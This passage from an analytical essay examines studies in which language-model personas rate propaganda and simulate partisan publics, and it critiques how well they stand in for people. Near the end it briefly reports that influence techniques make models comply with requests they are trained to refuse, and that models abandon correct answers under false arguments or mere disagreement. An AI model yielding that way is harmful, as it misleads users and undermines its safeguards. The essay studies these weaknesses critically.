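| Tweets, left-leaning | 3.36 | 2.41 | −0.94 |
| Tweets, right-leaning | 3.43 | 3.43 | 0.00 |
| News, neutral persona | 3.18 | 3.05 | −0.13 |
| News, left-leaning | 3.15 | 3.04 | −0.11 |
| News, right-leaning | 3.39 | 3.55 | +0.16 |

The left-leaning and right-leaning personas gave ordinary tweets nearly the same ratings but differed by one point on tweets that used a persuasion technique. The difference in the techniques' effect on the two groups (right minus left) was 0.94 points for tweets and 0.28 for news.

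Taken at face value, the ratings show little benefit from using propaganda techniques. On Twitter, every persona rated plain messages at least as highly as those that used a technique. In the news passages, only the right-leaning persona rated messages with a technique higher, by a sixth of a point.

Antelmi and colleagues also estimated each technique separately, comparing every rating with the neutral persona's rating of ordinary messages. For all four techniques, the right-leaning persona endorsed tweets more than this baseline, by about half a point on average. It also rated ordinary tweets half a point above the baseline, so the difference comes from the persona, and the techniques add nothing to it.

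How the techniques rank within each persona depends much less on the baseline. Among tweets, name-calling and slogans generally lowered ratings most for the neutral and left-leaning personas, while fear appeals and loaded language did best with the right-leaning one. Fear appeals and loaded language therefore seem to outperform the other two techniques on both sides, so these results give no reason to use different techniques on the left and the right.

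In the news passages, name-calling again did worst with the neutral and left-leaning personas, but slogans did best with the right-leaning one. This ranking is less certain because the number of news passages per technique ranged from 71 for the rarest of the four to 1,088 for the most common.

### Technique or subject

Nobody recorded the views a persona expressed about the war before it rated a tweet, so a high rating may only mean that the tweet fits the role, not that it changed those views. Antelmi and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim to have measured persuasion.

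A bigger problem for comparing techniques is that the messages differed in much more than technique. When the researchers sorted the tweets into topics by computer, 23% of those assigned to a topic fell under labels such as "Ukrainian Nazis" and "Azov Nazis". Others fell under "NATO Threat" or "Donbass Genocide", though one topic was called "Putin Hitler". If tweets with a technique attacked Ukraine more often than the ordinary tweets did, and the models associate hostility to Ukraine with the American right, the right-leaning persona would rate those tweets higher than the left-leaning one even if the wording had no influence.

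The news results are consistent with this explanation. The differential effect was less than a third as large across their wider range of subjects. The right-leaning persona's ratings rose most on subjects such as border security and immigration arrests, on which the right has a well-known position. Antelmi and colleagues suggest a related possibility, that the models have learned which techniques are typical of left-wing and right-wing media.

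An experimenter could separate the effect of technique from that of subject by writing each claim in a loaded version and a plain one that serves as its control, with equal numbers of claims favouring Ukraine and Russia. If, for example, the right-leaning persona rated the loaded versions 0.3 points higher than the plain ones for claims on both sides, the difference would be a response to the wording, since a position on the war couldn't explain it.

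The phrasing of the question had a large effect on the ratings. In a second version, the researchers asked to what extent the model would support the message and reversed the scale, so that 1 meant strong support. After they converted the answers back to the original scale, ratings of tweets differed from the originals by 1.05 points on average, and 29% differed by two points or more. The main patterns stayed broadly the same because errors in both directions partly cancel over thousands of messages, but the rating of any single message is unreliable.

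The standard errors of about 0.02 also understate the uncertainty about how another model would behave, partly because only six were tested. The regression allows some models to give higher scores than others overall (for ordinary tweets, Mistral averaged 2.5 as a neutral user and Phi averaged 3.2). But it assumes that techniques and personas affect all six models equally, even though the partisan split was clearest in Llama, Qwen and Aya.

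### Whether personas resemble real partisans

No people rated the messages in this experiment, so the ratings describe how six models portray the left and the right, and those portrayals could be wrong.

A study in *Scientific Reports* set a similar task but had human answers to compare with. According to Revista Bula's *IA já consegue prever o que você vai curtir nas redes*, 1,511 Serbian adults said how they would react to 56 simulated social media posts, and 27 models tried to predict each person's reactions from a profile. The models were right 70.7% of the time on average, while always guessing the most common answer would have been right about 79.3% of the time.

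When the models only had to predict whether the person would like or dislike a post, the best ones reached a balanced accuracy of about 65.5%. This measure averages the success rates for likes and dislikes, so guessing gives 50%. Adding more detail to the profiles hardly helped.

Models do worse at representing how groups differ. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) had four models play people with given demographic traits and answer questions from an American survey and a 63-country survey. They calculated how much of the variation in answers came from group membership. Politics accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but it accounted for as much as 67% in the models' answers.

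Chen and colleagues compared groups as a marketer would and found that the models exaggerated the gaps between them two- to fourfold. A marketer relying on the models would have targeted the wrong group in half of the American cases and most of the international ones. In up to 41% of the international cases, the models produced a division between groups that doesn't exist among real people. The larger models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.6, stereotyped at least as strongly as the smallest one.

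If the same exaggeration applied to propaganda, the one-point gap between the left-leaning and right-leaning personas would correspond to a quarter or half a point among people. This is only a rough guess, because Chen and colleagues studied ordinary survey questions.

Short persona prompts make exaggeration likely, because a model told only to be right-leaning has little to draw on except a generic picture of a typical conservative. Antelmi and colleagues also set the models to answer with almost no randomness, so their experiment resembles a survey of six conservatives who answered thousands of questions. Answers from a larger group of real conservatives would vary more, since they disagree about Ukraine and some dislike slogans.

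*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) confirms that simulated publics are more polarised than real ones and vary less within each party. Adding random noise to the answers didn't correct this, but giving the simulated people in each party lasting differences from one another helped. A cohort in an experiment needs this variety too, because a technique might work on some members of a party and put off others.

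Giving the model more information about real individuals also reduces exaggeration. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* reports simulations of 1,052 Americans using Claude Opus 5.5. The average correlation between an attitude and ideology was 0.26 among the people themselves. It was 0.57 in simulations prompted with demographics, and 0.38 in simulations given a two-hour interview and survey answers from each person. The interviews and surveys cut the exaggeration by 60%, but collecting them removes much of the advantage of simulating people.

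Training a model to be a good assistant may make it a worse stand-in for people. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* describes a study covering about 208,000 people that compared models before and after this training. In nearly every comparison, the version from before the training predicted people's answers better. All six models that rated the propaganda had this training. Antelmi and colleagues suggest this may be why the neutral persona gave tweets that used a technique ratings close to "unlikely", since assistants, unlike typical social media users, are trained to be moderate on political subjects.

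### Predicting who will respond more

A model that exaggerates partisans' opinions, for example by making conservatives too conservative, might still accurately predict how far an argument would move them. Checking this requires experiments where researchers know how far arguments actually moved people.

One large study tested whether GPT-4 could predict the results of 70 American survey experiments, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4 received the experiments' materials and fictional profiles with traits such as age, education and party, and answered as each person. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues first reported the work in 2024, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, with a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects. The 2026 *Nature* version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*,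 again found a strong correlation, but the predicted effects were too large. They were about twice the actual size, according to taz's *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*. On a second set of 15 very large studies, the correlation was lower, though similar to that of expert forecasters.

These are impressive results for choosing between messages, but a model can achieve them without knowing anything about how audiences differ. Here is an invented example in which it predicts the same effect for both parties:

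| Effect on support | Democrats | Republicans | Prediction for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | +2 points | +3 points | +4 points |
| Message B | +5 points | +5 points | +10 points |
| Message C | +8 points | +7 points | +16 points |

Within each party, the predicted effects correlate perfectly with the actual effects, although they are about twice as large. But the model predicts no difference between the parties for any message, so it misses that message A works slightly better on Republicans and message C on Democrats. This is a realistic danger because Coppock found that different groups usually shift in the same direction by similar amounts. A good forecast of the average effect is then also a good forecast for each group, so a high correlation within groups doesn't show that the model can predict the differences between them.

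Interactions are a more direct test. Cui, Li and Zhou repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants. *The AI interviewer*, an article that discusses their work, reports that GPT-4 recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. Not all interactions involve audience traits. Some of the published interactions were probably false positives, for the reasons given at the start, and even a perfect simulation would not reproduce them. The 47% therefore probably understates how well GPT-4 recovers real interactions, but by an unknown amount.

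*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) compares people and models within each party in an experiment on affordable housing. The quantity of interest is a contrast between homeowners and renters:

| Owner–renter contrast | People | Qwen | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | −0.194 | −0.181 | −0.206 |
| Republicans | −0.335 | −0.044 | −0.069 |
| Independents | −0.326 | −0.500 | −0.175 |
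| Simple average | −0.285 | −0.242 | −0.150 |

Qwen's average is close to the human one because it greatly understated the contrast among Republicans and overstated it among independents. Someone who checked only the average would conclude that Qwen simulates people well. Among people, the contrast was larger for Republicans than for Democrats, but in both models it was smaller. A third model, Gemma 3, showed no difference between owners and renters among either Republicans or independents. Some of the human differences between parties may be noise, but noise is unlikely to explain errors as large as Qwen's 0.29 for Republicans.

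Newer models still exaggerate effects. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* includes five experiments that both the participants and their simulations completed. With demographic prompts, Claude Opus 5.5 exaggerated effects by a median factor of 8.2. Interviews and survey answers reduced this to 4.9. Part of the exaggeration, a little over a third in the simulations with interviews, arises because the simulated people vary too little, which inflates Cohen's d.

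In one of the five experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 also predicted significant effects where the effect among people was practically zero (d = 0.04). The simulated effect was 0.23 with demographic prompts and −0.16 with survey answers, so two researchers who simulated the same experiment with different profiles could have reached opposite conclusions.

A model that predicts average effects where none exist may well predict nonexistent differences between audiences too. These five experiments can't test this well, because the human subgroups differed about as rarely as chance would predict. Testing whether models can predict such differences requires large human experiments in which the differences clearly exist. The Spanish-language advertisements that attracted bilingual voters and put off others would be a good case if the models' training data didn't already describe them.

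In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on individual answers from 210 experiments with 400,491 participants, which improved predictions for studies the models hadn't seen. The method seems promising for predicting average effects. It may do less for predicting differences in effect between audiences, because most experiments were too small to measure them and so give a model little to learn from.

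For now, a campaign could reasonably use simulations to discard messages that look weak for everyone, then test the rest on people. Using simulations to choose the audience for each message is much riskier. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) observe that researchers have little guidance on when simulated participants support valid conclusions about people. Realistic-looking answers are not enough, as the title of *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) indicates.

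### Personas that persuade each other

For the master's thesis *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (Eindhoven University of Technology, 2025), Roy had two language models discuss propagandistic statements, one as a convincer and the other as a sceptic. Each model had a detailed persona, and the personas in a pair were 0, 50 or 90% similar. Roy would have preferred human sceptics but lacked the time and money to recruit them.

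Research on identity appeals suggests that there would be more persuasion between similar personas, since people pay closer attention to members of their own group. But such a result would be weak evidence about people. The models learned from text that includes a great deal of social psychology, and a model playing a Catholic nurse may give way to another Catholic nurse because that is what usually happens in such text. A convincer with a similar background may also choose examples that suit the sceptic, in which case the added persuasion would come from better arguments rather than shared identity.

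Another difficulty is that the measure Roy used doesn't show which way the sceptic's opinion moved. Roy compared the sceptic's answers before and after the discussion using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if the two distributions of answers are the same and grows as they differ. A sceptic whose agreement rises from 50 to 70% gets the same score as one whose agreement falls from 50 to 30%. A higher score between similar personas could therefore include some backlash, which only the separate percentages would show.

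An experimenter could test the effect of identity more cleanly by holding the argument fixed. A model playing the sceptic would read the same text twice, once from a speaker who shares the sceptic's background and once from a speaker who doesn't. People would then read the same texts from the same speakers. If a shared background added 5 points among people and 20 among personas, the models would get the direction of the effect right but greatly exaggerate its size.

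### Arguing a model out of a fact

Factual questions avoid the main weakness of endorsement ratings, because an experimenter knows the right answer and can record a model's answer before presenting the argument. Antelmi and colleagues review several such experiments. Fastowski and Kasneci found in 2024 that exposure to misinformation can move models' answers away from the facts. The same year, Xu and colleagues investigated how models respond to misinformation in persuasive conversations. In 2025, Han and colleagues found that training a model to follow instructions changes how susceptible it is to false information.

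Persuasion can affect what models do as well as what they answer. Lennart Meincke and colleagues reported in *PNAS* in 2026 that classic influence principles make models more likely to comply with requests they are trained to refuse.

Willingness to change answers can help a model as well as hurt it, because some of its answers are wrong. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, then reads a false argument against each correct answer and gives up 20 of them, so it yields to a quarter of the false arguments. If true arguments lead it to correct 5 of its 20 wrong answers, it yields to a quarter of those as well, and seems unable to tell good arguments from bad ones. If it corrects 15, it yields to three quarters of the true arguments and is much better at judging them. An experiment with only false arguments can't distinguish these two cases, and might lead a developer to train the model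 to be stubborn in both.

The technique also needs its own control, in which the user disagrees without giving an argument, because some models may give way to any disagreement. Suppose this control makes the same model give up 18 of its 80 correct answers, and an appeal to an invented expert makes it give up 20. The appeal to authority would have added only two, and the other 18 would reflect deference to the user.
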